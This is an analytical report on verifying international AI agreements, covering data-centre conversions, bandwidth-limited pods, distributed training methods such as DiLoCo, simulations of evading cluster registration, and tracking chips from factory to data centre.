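- In August 2025 it bought 4,200 Nvidia B200 chips for about $193 million, including other equipment, or $46,000 per chip. According to The Energy Mag's *IREN Doubles GPU Fleet With $193M Blackwell Purchase to Accelerate AI Pivot* (2025), they were for a 50 MW site in British Columbia that could hold up to 20,000 such chips.
- In March 2026, IREN (2026) announced orders for more than 50,000 newer B300 chips for existing halls in British Columbia and Texas, with delivery in the second half of the year. It expected to spend about $3.5 billion on the chips, servers, storage, networking and labour, or nearly $70,000 per chip.
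- In May 2026, IREN (2026) announced a contract to put chips into 60 MW of existing halls at Childress, Texas, and aimed to start bringing them into service in early 2027. At the British Columbia site's ratio of chips to power, 60 MW would support about 24,000 chips.

These schedules run from four months to somewhat under a year, including time spent waiting for chips to arrive. A new data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months. The schedules are company targets, however, and IREN already had the power, buildings and staff.

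Other conversions involve much more construction. Core Scientific is redirecting about 300 MW from mining at one site, according to Son Dakika's *Bitcoin madencisi Core Scientific'ten yapay zeka ev dönüşümü*. It has laid the foundations for the first new hall there and expects to open it in early 2027. Satellite images could track this work as easily as any other building project. They would show much less of IREN's work inside existing halls, though new cooling equipment might still reveal it.

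Factories can also provide a shell and a power supply. xAI's Colossus began in a converted factory in Memphis, according to Data Center Frontier. xAI says it built the first cluster there, with 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days. Few owners could match that, but a company with enough money and chips can. Son Dakika reports that the miner TeraWulf bought an aluminium plant in Kentucky for $200 million and plans to convert it. IREN paid about the same for 4,200 chips, so a site can be a small part of the cost of a large cluster.

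Clusters housed in containers depend even less on the building. A 12-metre container can hold about 100 H100-equivalents, so ten could hold about 1,000 and would need about 1 MW. An owner could assemble and test them elsewhere, then move them to any yard or warehouse with enough power and cooling.

A building's label or past use is therefore weak evidence of its current use. An agreement that exempted Bitcoin mines, for example, would exempt some of the best places to put an AI cluster. Inspectors could not reliably detect a conversion from electricity records, because mines also run around the clock. IREN's electricity costs fell in early 2026 because it removed mining machines before the AI chips were running, but an operator could hide such a dip by converting one hall at a time.

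Even when power use stands out, observers may mistake its cause. Before Ben Gagnon joined Bitfarms and became its chief executive, he ran a small cryptocurrency mine in a family home in Taipei. According to Tully, the mine used ten times as much electricity as a typical home, and the police kept raiding the house because they thought the family was growing marijuana.

### Switching a cluster to other work

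Once installed, the chips can do many jobs because AI consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text. Answering a customer's question involves much the same multiplication but doesn't change the model. The same model can help a company plan deliveries or an army plan supplies.

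Many scientific simulations also run on AI chips, although some need arithmetic more precise than recent chips can do quickly. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from climate, molecular or financial modelling.

To switch jobs, an operator stops one program, loads another model and its data, and starts again. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 GB, which a 400-gigabit-per-second data centre link could transfer in about 16 seconds. Restarting thousands of chips takes longer, probably minutes or hours if the software and data are ready.

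Some clusters would take longer to convert from inference (running trained models) to training. A cluster built only for inference may lack the fast network that large training runs need, and an inspector could see one being installed. A commercial operator would also have to take chips away from paying customers, who would notice. But many clusters already do both. IREN, for instance, offers its chips for training and inference.

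The time needed to convert a facility determines how often an inspector must visit. The owner of a multipurpose chemical plant has to obtain the right ingredients, prepare the equipment and clean up afterwards. If that takes two months, an inspector who visits monthly has a reasonable chance of finding some sign of it. A training run may also last two months, but its operator can save the work, load a customer-service chatbot before the inspector gets inside, and resume the run when the inspector leaves. Even weekly visits would reveal little about what the chips do in between, so an inspector would need records or instruments that cover the whole period.

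### Reinforcement learning and the training boundary

Many proposals for AI agreements restrict training and leave inference alone. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This distinction is fairly clear in pre-training, but much less so in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's ability to solve problems:

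1. The model attempts a large number of tasks, such as mathematics problems, often several times each. This is inference.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts.
3. The developer's software uses the scores to adjust the model, so that successful approaches become more likely. This is training in the narrow sense.
4. The adjusted model goes back to the first step and tries again.

Generating the attempts can take most of the chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives figures for Llama 3.1 405B that allow a rough estimate. Each H100 processed about 165 tokens a second during training, but produced only about 62 a second when the model generated text. If a developer generated attempts at that speed and trained on all of them, generation would take about 73% of the chips' time, or about 91% if the developer discarded three quarters of the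 attempts.

The generation speed comes from a test on only 16 chips, and a better arrangement could be much faster. Generation's share of the work could also be quite different if a limit counted FLOP rather than chip-hours. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, so generation would be only 25% of the FLOP if the developer trained on every attempt, and 57% if the developer trained on a quarter of them.

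An agreement that counted only the third step would let a developer do much of the work outside the limit. If it also counted the first step, inspectors would have to tell attempts at training tasks from answers to customers. The chips do the same work in both cases, and the difference is whether the developer later trains on the text. A developer could even store ordinary answers and decide months later to train on them.

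*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises a similar concern about synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from. If generating this data came to use most of the computing needed to train a model, restrictions on the training step would cover only a small part of that computing. One answer is to limit all large-scale AI computing, but that would also restrict the services that many proposals try to protect.

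### A narrow link between groups of chips

An agreement could make clusters harder to convert instead of monitoring them for conversion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Scher and Thiergart, proposes dividing a cluster into pods of 128 H100 chips. Chips within a pod could exchange data at full speed, but the pod's link to the outside would be extremely slow.

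The idea relies on the two kinds of work needing to move very different amounts of data. In one common training method, each pod holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After each batch, the pods share their gradients, the calculated adjustments to the model. Each parameter has one gradient, so each pod training a Llama-sized model has to send and receive about 810 GB. Meta's training run processed a batch every 6.2 seconds, so at that pace each pod would have to move 131 GB a second in each direction.

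A pod that answers questions needs to exchange only text. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. A pod could read about 40,000 tokens a second, which would need only 85 KB a second of bandwidth.

The two needs differ by a factor of about 1.5 million, but researchers have found ways to train over slower connections. To allow for this, Scher and Thiergart assumed that pods could share gradients 100 times less often and compress them to a hundredth of their size. They then chose a limit between the two needs.

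| Traffic between a pod and the outside | Data rate in one direction |
|---|---|
| Gradients in ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Gradients with less frequent, compressed updates | 13.1 MB/s |
| Suggested limit | 125 KB/s (1 megabit per second) |
| Text the model reads | 85 KB/s |
| Text the model writes | 17 KB/s |

Under this limit, sharing gradients would take about 100 times too long even with the better methods. A single pod could still train by itself, but it would need about 19 years to do 54 days of work on Meta's 16,384 chips. Pods could also each hold different layers of the model and pass intermediate results along, but Scher and Thiergart calculated that this would run at about one two-thousandth of Llama's training speed, even if the pods compressed the data a hundredfold.

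An earlier American executive order, issued in 2023 and revoked by the next administration in January 2025, set a similar limit. It required reports on clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations a second and a network speed of 100 gigabits a second. That speed is about 950 times what Scher and Thiergart's improved training method would need. A network threshold meant to exclude only clusters that cannot train large models together would have to be much lower.

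The pod limit would inconvenience honest operators. Loading Llama into a pod through the slow link would take 75 days, so the plan needs a switch that restores full speed periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. Images and video might not fit through the link. Inspectors would need cameras and regular access to check that nobody had added a cable, and might have to enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but they would not need to see the operator's code, data or model.

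Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the proposal than these practical difficulties. A pod generating training attempts would send out only 17 KB a second, well within the limit. Another cluster could collect the attempts and adjust the model, and the pods could load the new version in the next full-speed period. With one such period every two days, the pods could load about 15 new versions a month. Developers normally update the model far more often, so this would slow reinforcement learning considerably but not stop it. Synthetic data generation would hardly be affected, because the model that writes the data does not have to change.

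The evidence for the proposal is a calculation based on one model, with numbers that the paper presents as illustrative. According to the paper, the equipment could be ready in less than two years, and better training methods probably will not close the gap. But the paper's own allowance for such methods already shrinks the gap from 1.5 million to about 150, though compressing the text could widen it again. The evidence that the limit would work is fairly strong for ordinary pre-training but weak for methods that rely on inference. An operator willing to break the agreement openly could also undo the limit by reconnecting the pods with fast cables.

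### Chips built only for inference

A limit that someone could remove by plugging in a cable would be harder to remove if it were built into the chip. Scher and Thiergart include chips that can run models but not train them among the technologies that researchers should start developing early. Such a chip might have too little memory to store the gradients and other working data that training requires. A more extreme design could build one trained model permanently into the circuits.

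Bitcoin chips show that this kind of specialisation can work. Nobody can use one to train a language model, so an inspector who identifies one does not have to check what it is computing. But specialised chips can lose their value when their owner converts a site. IREN (2026) wrote off $638.8 million in the year to June 2026, mainly because it was retiring mining hardware as it converted its sites. A chip that could run only one AI model might lose its value even sooner, because AI models change quickly.

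A chip that can only run AI models is harder to design than one that can only mine Bitcoin, because running any model the owner chooses is a much broader task and uses the same basic multiplications as training. Many chips sold for inference are more efficient at it but can still train models. An inference-only chip would also do nothing about the millions of general-purpose chips already in use, and it could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning. For now, inference-only chips are better treated as a research project than as something an agreement could depend on.

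### Software that prevents larger clusters

The US Commerce Department briefly considered using software to control how exported chips connect. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, in The Business Times, describes a draft rule that Reuters saw in early March 2026. Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence. They could have avoided one if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to use software that prevented the chips from being linked into a larger cluster.

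Larger buyers would have faced stricter conditions. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, owners of medium-sized installations would have had to disclose how they used them and allow American inspectors to visit. Buyers of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have had to negotiate directly with the US government.

The exemption addressed a weakness in size limits. A hundred buyers could each order 1,000 chips and later combine them into a cluster of 100,000. Software might prevent this by refusing connections to chips not on an approved list. This check would cost much less than inspecting every small site, and most small buyers would lose little because they never intended to build a huge cluster.

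But the owner of a chip controls the machine around it and has plenty of time to look for a way past the software. The exporter's monitoring might reveal tampering, but it might fail if the owner disconnected the chips from the internet. Even if the software worked perfectly, a buyer could use up to 1,000 chips together. A thousand GB300s can do more arithmetic than 2,000 H100s, so the draft's "small" installation is far larger than Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128.

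The rule never took effect, so it provides no evidence about whether the software would have worked. The department withdrew it on 13 March, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, and an official said it had only ever been a draft.

A different rule, in force since 19 November 2026, addresses conversion by law rather than by software. It covers data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule can apply when an owner transfers chips for such use long after the original export. The rule also adds up the computing power a customer uses across "linked data centers". The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading 2,000 of them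 over four connected buildings.

The rule depends on what the companies involved know about the customer and the use. It does not distinguish between training and inference, so officials would not have to determine which one a cluster was running, the hardest question about its workload. They would still have to find out who was using the chips and which buildings were being used together.

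## How small can a cluster be and still matter?

Even a tiny cluster can matter if it is used to run a finished model. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. Limits on training rely on this difference, because inspectors can leave small clusters alone if only a very large one can produce a dangerous model.

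Two developments could undermine that assumption. Distributed training lets a developer train one model on clusters in several places that exchange updates over a network, so each cluster can be small. Better training methods reduce the total computing a model needs.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, groups of chips share their gradients after every batch, and none can start the next until the exchange is complete. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data centre exchange tens of gigabytes. An internet connection typically carries a few hundred megabits a second, hundreds of times less than a link between those servers.

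Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. If each gradient takes up 32 bits and has to travel both to and from a site with a 60-megabit connection, one exchange takes

(2 × 671 billion × 32 bits) ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3's training involved about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take roughly 5,000 years.

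### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is a method that researchers introduced in 2023. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for *H* steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference sums up all the changes it made during those steps.
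4. The sites average their differences, use the average to update the shared model, and start again.

For *M* sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ_old − θ_*m*)

where θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round and θ_*m* is site *m*'s copy at the end. The sites communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step, so traffic falls by a factor of *H*. The original experiments went up to 500 steps with only a small loss in the model's performance, Epoch AI reports.

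Developers can also make each message smaller. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. They used 2 bits for each number's value and 12 bits for its position, so each block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site kept a record of what it had not sent and added it to later messages. Because the sites also communicated only once every 30 steps, total traffic was more than 4,000 times lower than in ordinary training.

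The main drawback is that the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging two good copies can produce a model worse than either. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much to train an equally good model. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as a single site if every further eightfold increase had the same effect, but nobody has trained a model on nearly that many sites.

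The first versions of DiLoCo also had to wait for the slowest site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a version in which each site keeps working while a central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready. In a simulation of hardware failures across 2.4 million chips, a single tightly linked group spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for 16 independent groups. Google has ordinary reasons to want this reliability, but it could also let an illegal network keep training after inspectors shut down one site.

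Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because most sites only have to generate attempts and can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model.

### The largest models trained this way

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train models over the internet. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the companies do this mainly because five gigawatts of electricity are hard to find in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10 GW training run could use about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each of those sites would be easy to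 see from space, so the internet projects are a better test of what small clusters can do.

| Model | Parameters | Total FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 sites at a time, with at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 nodes over 40 days, mostly with consumer graphics chips |
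| Llama 3.1 405B (2024), for comparison | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 16,384 H100s in a data centre |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest of these projects by total FLOP. Its sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. On most of the tests that Lidin and colleagues report, the model scored within a few points of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. The comparison doesn't show that distributed training is as effective as ordinary training, because the two models learned from different text. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B used about 80 times as much computing as Covenant-72B.

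*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rival for the record, a model with 107 billion parameters pre-trained over a 1-gigabit connection. 0G Labs (2026), a company involved in the work, points out that this model is 48% larger than Covenant-72B. But total FLOP depends on how much text a model processes as well as on its size, so the parameter counts alone don't show which run used more FLOP.

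Pluralis-8B is a much smaller model, but its training was spread more widely. No participant held the whole model, and people could join or leave at any time. Avraham and colleagues measured the training run as 63% as efficient as one in a data centre with H100s. At the same pace, those volunteers would need about 160 years to match the computing that went into Llama 3.1 405B.

### A simulation with 625 small sites

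In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a rich developer that, unlike these projects, tries to hide. The developer wants to use as much computing as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, but without any cluster large enough to require registration. The registration threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, the strictest that Rahman found in any proposal. The sites have ordinary 100-megabit internet connections.

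Rahman gives the developer 740 days, using a formula for the longest training run that makes sense:

*T* = 1 ÷ (*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. If they are high, a developer that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake one that began a long run earlier. At recent rates, the limit on a run's useful length is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict agreement would slow growth to 6% a year for hardware efficiency, 50% for software efficiency and 3% for investment, which extends the limit to about two years.

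The simulator then estimates how much of the computing is useful. It multiplies the total by an efficiency factor with three main parts:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep

The first factor, η_H, accounts for the loss from communicating less often and is about 0.94 for this run. The second, η_comp, accounts for the loss from compressing the messages and is about 0.99. The third, η_rep, accounts for the loss from averaging copies that have drifted apart. The three multiply to give η, which is 0.15, so η_rep must be about 0.16, and drift causes by far the most loss.

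To match Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer needs 625 sites, hardware worth $441 million and the full two years. The chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, 6.6 times as many as a single data centre would need for the same result.

Each site also has to fit the model into its own memory, so the developer trains one with 250 billion parameters. That is too small for so much computing, and the model learns less from each additional piece of text. After adjusting for this, Rahman estimates that a well-designed run in one data centre could produce an equally good model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. On that measure, only about a twentieth of the computing is useful, and the result falls well short of Llama.

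| Computing target | Number of sites | Hardware cost | FLOP for an equally good model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman argues that the last column is too pessimistic, because developers often deliberately train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. That justifies ignoring modest overtraining, but the 625-site run uses 26 times the ideal amount of text, or about 166 trillion tokens by the standard formula in the paper. That is more than ten times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on, and the developer would probably have to reuse the same text many times. Rahman acknowledges the simulation assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text, which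 favours the developer.

The efficiency estimates are also uncertain. They come from experiments with at most 16 model copies and 16 billion parameters. Epoch AI's simpler rule, which draws on some of the same experiments, implies a penalty of about 3.5 for 625 sites, roughly half Rahman's estimate. Better methods could reduce the penalty further.

The evidence is strongest for smaller training runs. Two sites are enough for 10^24 FLOP, so the simulator does not have to extrapolate to hundreds of copies. Covenant-72B has already reached about half that amount in training over the internet. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore be hard to enforce by watching only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. For larger runs, Rahman's conclusion that the method could produce models as capable as today's best goes beyond the results. Even the $3.8 billion network produces a model equivalent to only 2.1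 × 10^25 FLOP of training, about what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023.

### Limiting memory as well as speed

The simulated developer does well partly because the registration rule counts only computing speed, and some older chips are slow but have a lot of memory. Fifty of these chips are about as fast as 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 GB of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), while the H100s have 1,280 GB. The extra memory lets each site hold a larger model.

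Rahman therefore proposes that owners register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory, which sets the memory limit at 1,280 GB. (One sentence in the paper gives 4,000 GB, apparently by mistake.) The rule would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could train from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A developer could split a bigger model between sites, but would then have to send intermediate results over the internet as well. According to Rahman, developers would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP model would cost roughly 50% more.

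The memory limit is a sensible correction, but it would make evasion more expensive without preventing it, since a developer willing to spend $31 million might well spend $46 million. The increase in the number of sites is probably more useful, because each site needs equipment, a building and someone to look after it.

The threshold is also low enough that many owners of a single newer server would have to register. Eight of Nvidia's recent GB200 chips, about as many as a typical AI server holds, come to roughly 18 H100-equivalents by the figures in Rahman's paper. Rahman expects little burden on ordinary users because standard servers would fall below the threshold, which is true of servers with eight H100s but not of these newer ones.

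Rahman considers two other technical measures and rejects both. Capping internet speeds at 10 megabits a second instead of 100 would raise the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but the cap would have to apply to millions of ordinary customers. Monitoring internet traffic would be less disruptive but would probably not work, because the traffic is encrypted and no heavier than many households' normal use.

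### How much less computing a model needs each year

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. It improves as researchers find better model designs, training data and training methods. If it triples in a year, a developer can train an equally capable model with a third of the computing.

Researchers disagree widely about the pace. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's central estimate in December 2025 was about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that the computing needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This "catch-up" progress may be faster than progress at the frontier, because developers who follow can copy known methods and train on the answers of stronger models. It is also the more relevant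 measure if the danger lies in a capability that someone has already achieved.

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents and that the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. The time until 10,000 are enough is

*t* = ln(100,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ ln(*r*)

| Yearly reduction | Years until 10,000 are enough | Until 1,000 are enough | Until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
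| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to find, but detection from outside is already becoming unreliable at 10,000. In this example, the requirement falls to 10,000 within about two years even at the slowest of the four rates. The last column is much more speculative because it assumes the same rate continues while the requirement falls more than 6,000-fold.

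Falling requirements would also make up for the inefficiency of distributed training. If they fall 6-fold a year, they would offset the 6.6-fold penalty in the 625-site simulation in about 13 months. A developer that could not afford a distributed run this year might be able to next year.

An agreement could slow this progress by restricting research. If efficiency improved by only 50% a year, as Rahman assumes under a strict agreement, the fall from 100,000 to 10,000 would take 5.7 years. But research needs less equipment than a large training run, so secret research may be harder to detect. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, but warns that this would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

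### Would inspectors have to watch every computer?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, argues that AI is one more use of networked computers, so an authority that wanted to control AI computing would have to control all distributed computing. Pluralis-8B gives his argument some support, since its volunteers trained a language model on graphics chips that many people own for other reasons.

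One reply is that small sites still need a lot of chips in total. The 625-site run uses more than 31,000 specialised chips, equivalent to nearly 10,000 H100s, because distributed training divides the work without reducing it. Ordinary office computers and phones would contribute very little. An agreement could therefore focus on AI chips and leave most computers alone, provided inspectors knew where the chips were.

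Volunteer networks can be very large, however. Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly as many as GPT-4's training took, though communication losses would make the useful amount considerably smaller. Epoch AI thinks internet projects are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because they will struggle to gather enough chips. This obstacle may not apply to a government or large company, which may already own enough chips.

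Another reply is that the frontier advances too. Epoch AI estimated that frontier training runs grow about fivefold a year. Better methods help large developers as well as small ones, so a small cluster that can reproduce last year's best model may still be far behind this year's. This is a good answer if a government mainly wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but not if it is concerned about a fixed capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, which remains dangerous after better models appear. The reply is also weaker under an agreement that caps the largest runs, since a secret project could then catch up.

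The remaining reply is that coordination leaves traces. Rahman points out that hundreds of sites need a much larger team than one data centre does, and that every member of the team could report the project. Suppose each of the 625 sites had only a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one exposure over two years would be

1 − 0.999^1,250 ≈ 71%

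A developer could reduce the risk by finishing sooner. In six months, the same sites would do about a quarter of the work, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still nine times a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Finding one small cluster might not prove a violation. Unlike an undeclared enrichment plant, a cluster below the registration threshold is legal, so inspectors would have to show that it was part of a larger network. They might find evidence of this in its records or on its machines, but they would need a reason and permission to look.

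The traces are also easier to follow in some countries than in others. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but not very effective against states. A government could assign the work to people with security clearances, put the chips in buildings it already owns and hide the purchases in a military budget.

Mueller's objection is too strong for now, because training a leading model still takes thousands of specialised chips, and most of the world's computers are irrelevant to that task. But the objection would become more persuasive with each year of rapid algorithmic progress. Barnett, who thinks governments should preserve the option of restraining AI, accepts that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

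### How long thresholds can hold

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, gives no number of years for this. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how much untracked hardware would be too much, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. Governments may recognise a critical threshold only after passing it.

The paper ranks the changes by how hard they would be to reverse. It rates advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible, because people cannot unlearn a published method. Developing a dangerous model is also almost impossible to reverse. The leading openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and a developer has no reliable way to prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to watch very small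 clusters even if nobody trained another, because it could run on a few chips.

If distributed training made the current limits too loose, governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the size at which monitoring begins. Barnett warns that a lower threshold would make tracking harder and more intrusive. The paper recommends starting early by locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor how chips are used.

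Barnett and Rahman both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers proposed the treaty that both papers use as their model. Their agreement about what such a treaty needs is therefore not independent confirmation. The advice to act early is also based on uncertainty about when thresholds will fail, so it doesn't help much in deciding how low to set them.

The estimates of algorithmic progress at least show how quickly a fixed limit would go out of date. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP within two years to keep covering equally capable models. The Pluralis-8B volunteers supplied almost exactly that much computing in 40 days.

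## Can AI chips be counted from factory to data centre?

If a few thousand chips in an ordinary building can contribute to a forbidden training run, inspectors cannot rely on finding the building. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead, from the factory onwards.

### Why follow the chips

The two researchers first argue that a government could easily hide a small site. They imagine a secret training run spread over clusters of 5,000 H100s. Each cluster would use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which a government could supply without attracting attention. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts or more. They think searching for buildings might be enough if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

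They also argue that chips are closer than data centres to what an agreement regulates. A rule that made governments declare every data centre above 5 MW would cover hundreds of buildings without any AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would look for AI chips anyway. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that work other than AI used more than 80% of data centres' power. That share has probably fallen since, because much recent construction is for AI, but the problem of classified sites remains.

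The last part of the argument is that few companies can make AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could watch every factory.

The case for counting chips is strong for new ones but much weaker for those already in use. A chip that has dropped out of the records is probably in a secret data centre, so it is as hard to find as the data centre itself. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that lost or stolen chips would be difficult to recover, and they would also monitor data centres.

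### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip passes through several factories before it reaches a server. Koopmanschap and Barten identify the main makers at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | A toolmaker builds the machines that print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Fabrication | A factory, or fab, uses these machines to make the processors | TSMC (Taiwan) makes almost all of the advanced ones |
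| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers stack layers of fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Advanced packaging | A plant joins the processor and memory into one unit | TSMC, with no rival at a similar scale |

Inspectors could check the records from each of these stages against the others. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of memory and the three memory makers ship 80 million stacks in a year. Chipmakers could then have built at most 10 million chips. If they registered only 9 million, inspectors would ask what had happened to the other 8 million stacks. Some might be faulty or still in a warehouse, which inspectors could also check.

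China has a partly separate supply chain, in which Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC fabricates them. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older lithography machines and prints some layers in several passes, which is slower and wastes more silicon. Chinese companies are also developing their own high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at TSMC and the Korean memory makers would learn little about this production, so an agreement that included China would need inspectors in Chinese fabs too.

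Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. They think a secret fab for leading chips is infeasible today because the plant would be too large and complex. A secret fab would become more feasible if less advanced chips were enough to break the agreement, but it would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

Once chips leave the packaging plant, the supply chain widens to many server makers and many more resellers. The big smuggling cases of recent years involve this part of the chain, where monitoring TSMC would not help unless someone also recorded where each chip went next.

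### How a chip register would work

A register could follow each chip through its life like this:

1. Each government declares where its AI chips are and how many each site holds. Inspectors check a sample and compare the totals with the makers' sales records.
2. Inspectors at the packaging plants record a unique number for every new chip that passes its tests.
3. Whenever a chip changes owner or location, the old and new holders report it, much as Washington and Moscow reported the movements of numbered missiles.
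4. Inspectors visit data centres at short notice and ask to see chips that they have picked at random from the register.
5. When a chip breaks or its owner retires it, inspectors read its number and watch the owner destroy it before they remove it from the register.

Scher and Thiergart suggest adding cameras and perimeter controls if visits alone would leave someone enough time to move the chips. They also suggest moving chips into fewer, larger data centres, so that inspectors have fewer buildings to visit. A university could still own its chips and use them remotely. None of this needs new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

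Random checks can reveal missing chips even if inspectors see only a small share of the register. Suppose that a register lists 20 million chips and that 10,000 of them are missing. Inspectors who asked to see 6,000 chips would have about a 95% chance of asking for at least one of the missing ones. They would have to choose from the whole register and give owners too little time to borrow a chip from elsewhere. They would also need to check each chip's number, because an owner could otherwise move the same servers between sites and present them twice.

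Unregistered chips would not appear in such a sample, so the initial inventory of existing chips is the hardest step. Registering new chips is easier, but a gap in monitoring at the packaging plants would make the count unreliable, as the gap in monitoring at Iran's workshops did for centrifuges.

Owners could also remove working chips from the register by reporting them as broken. If they reported 5% of 20 million chips as broken each year, and one in fifty of those million chips still worked, 20,000 usable chips could disappear annually. Inspectors would have to test some of the reported chips and check that nobody had moved a working chip's number onto a dead one. Retired chips matter too, because a secret project might still use old chips that a commercial data centre scraps for using too much electricity.

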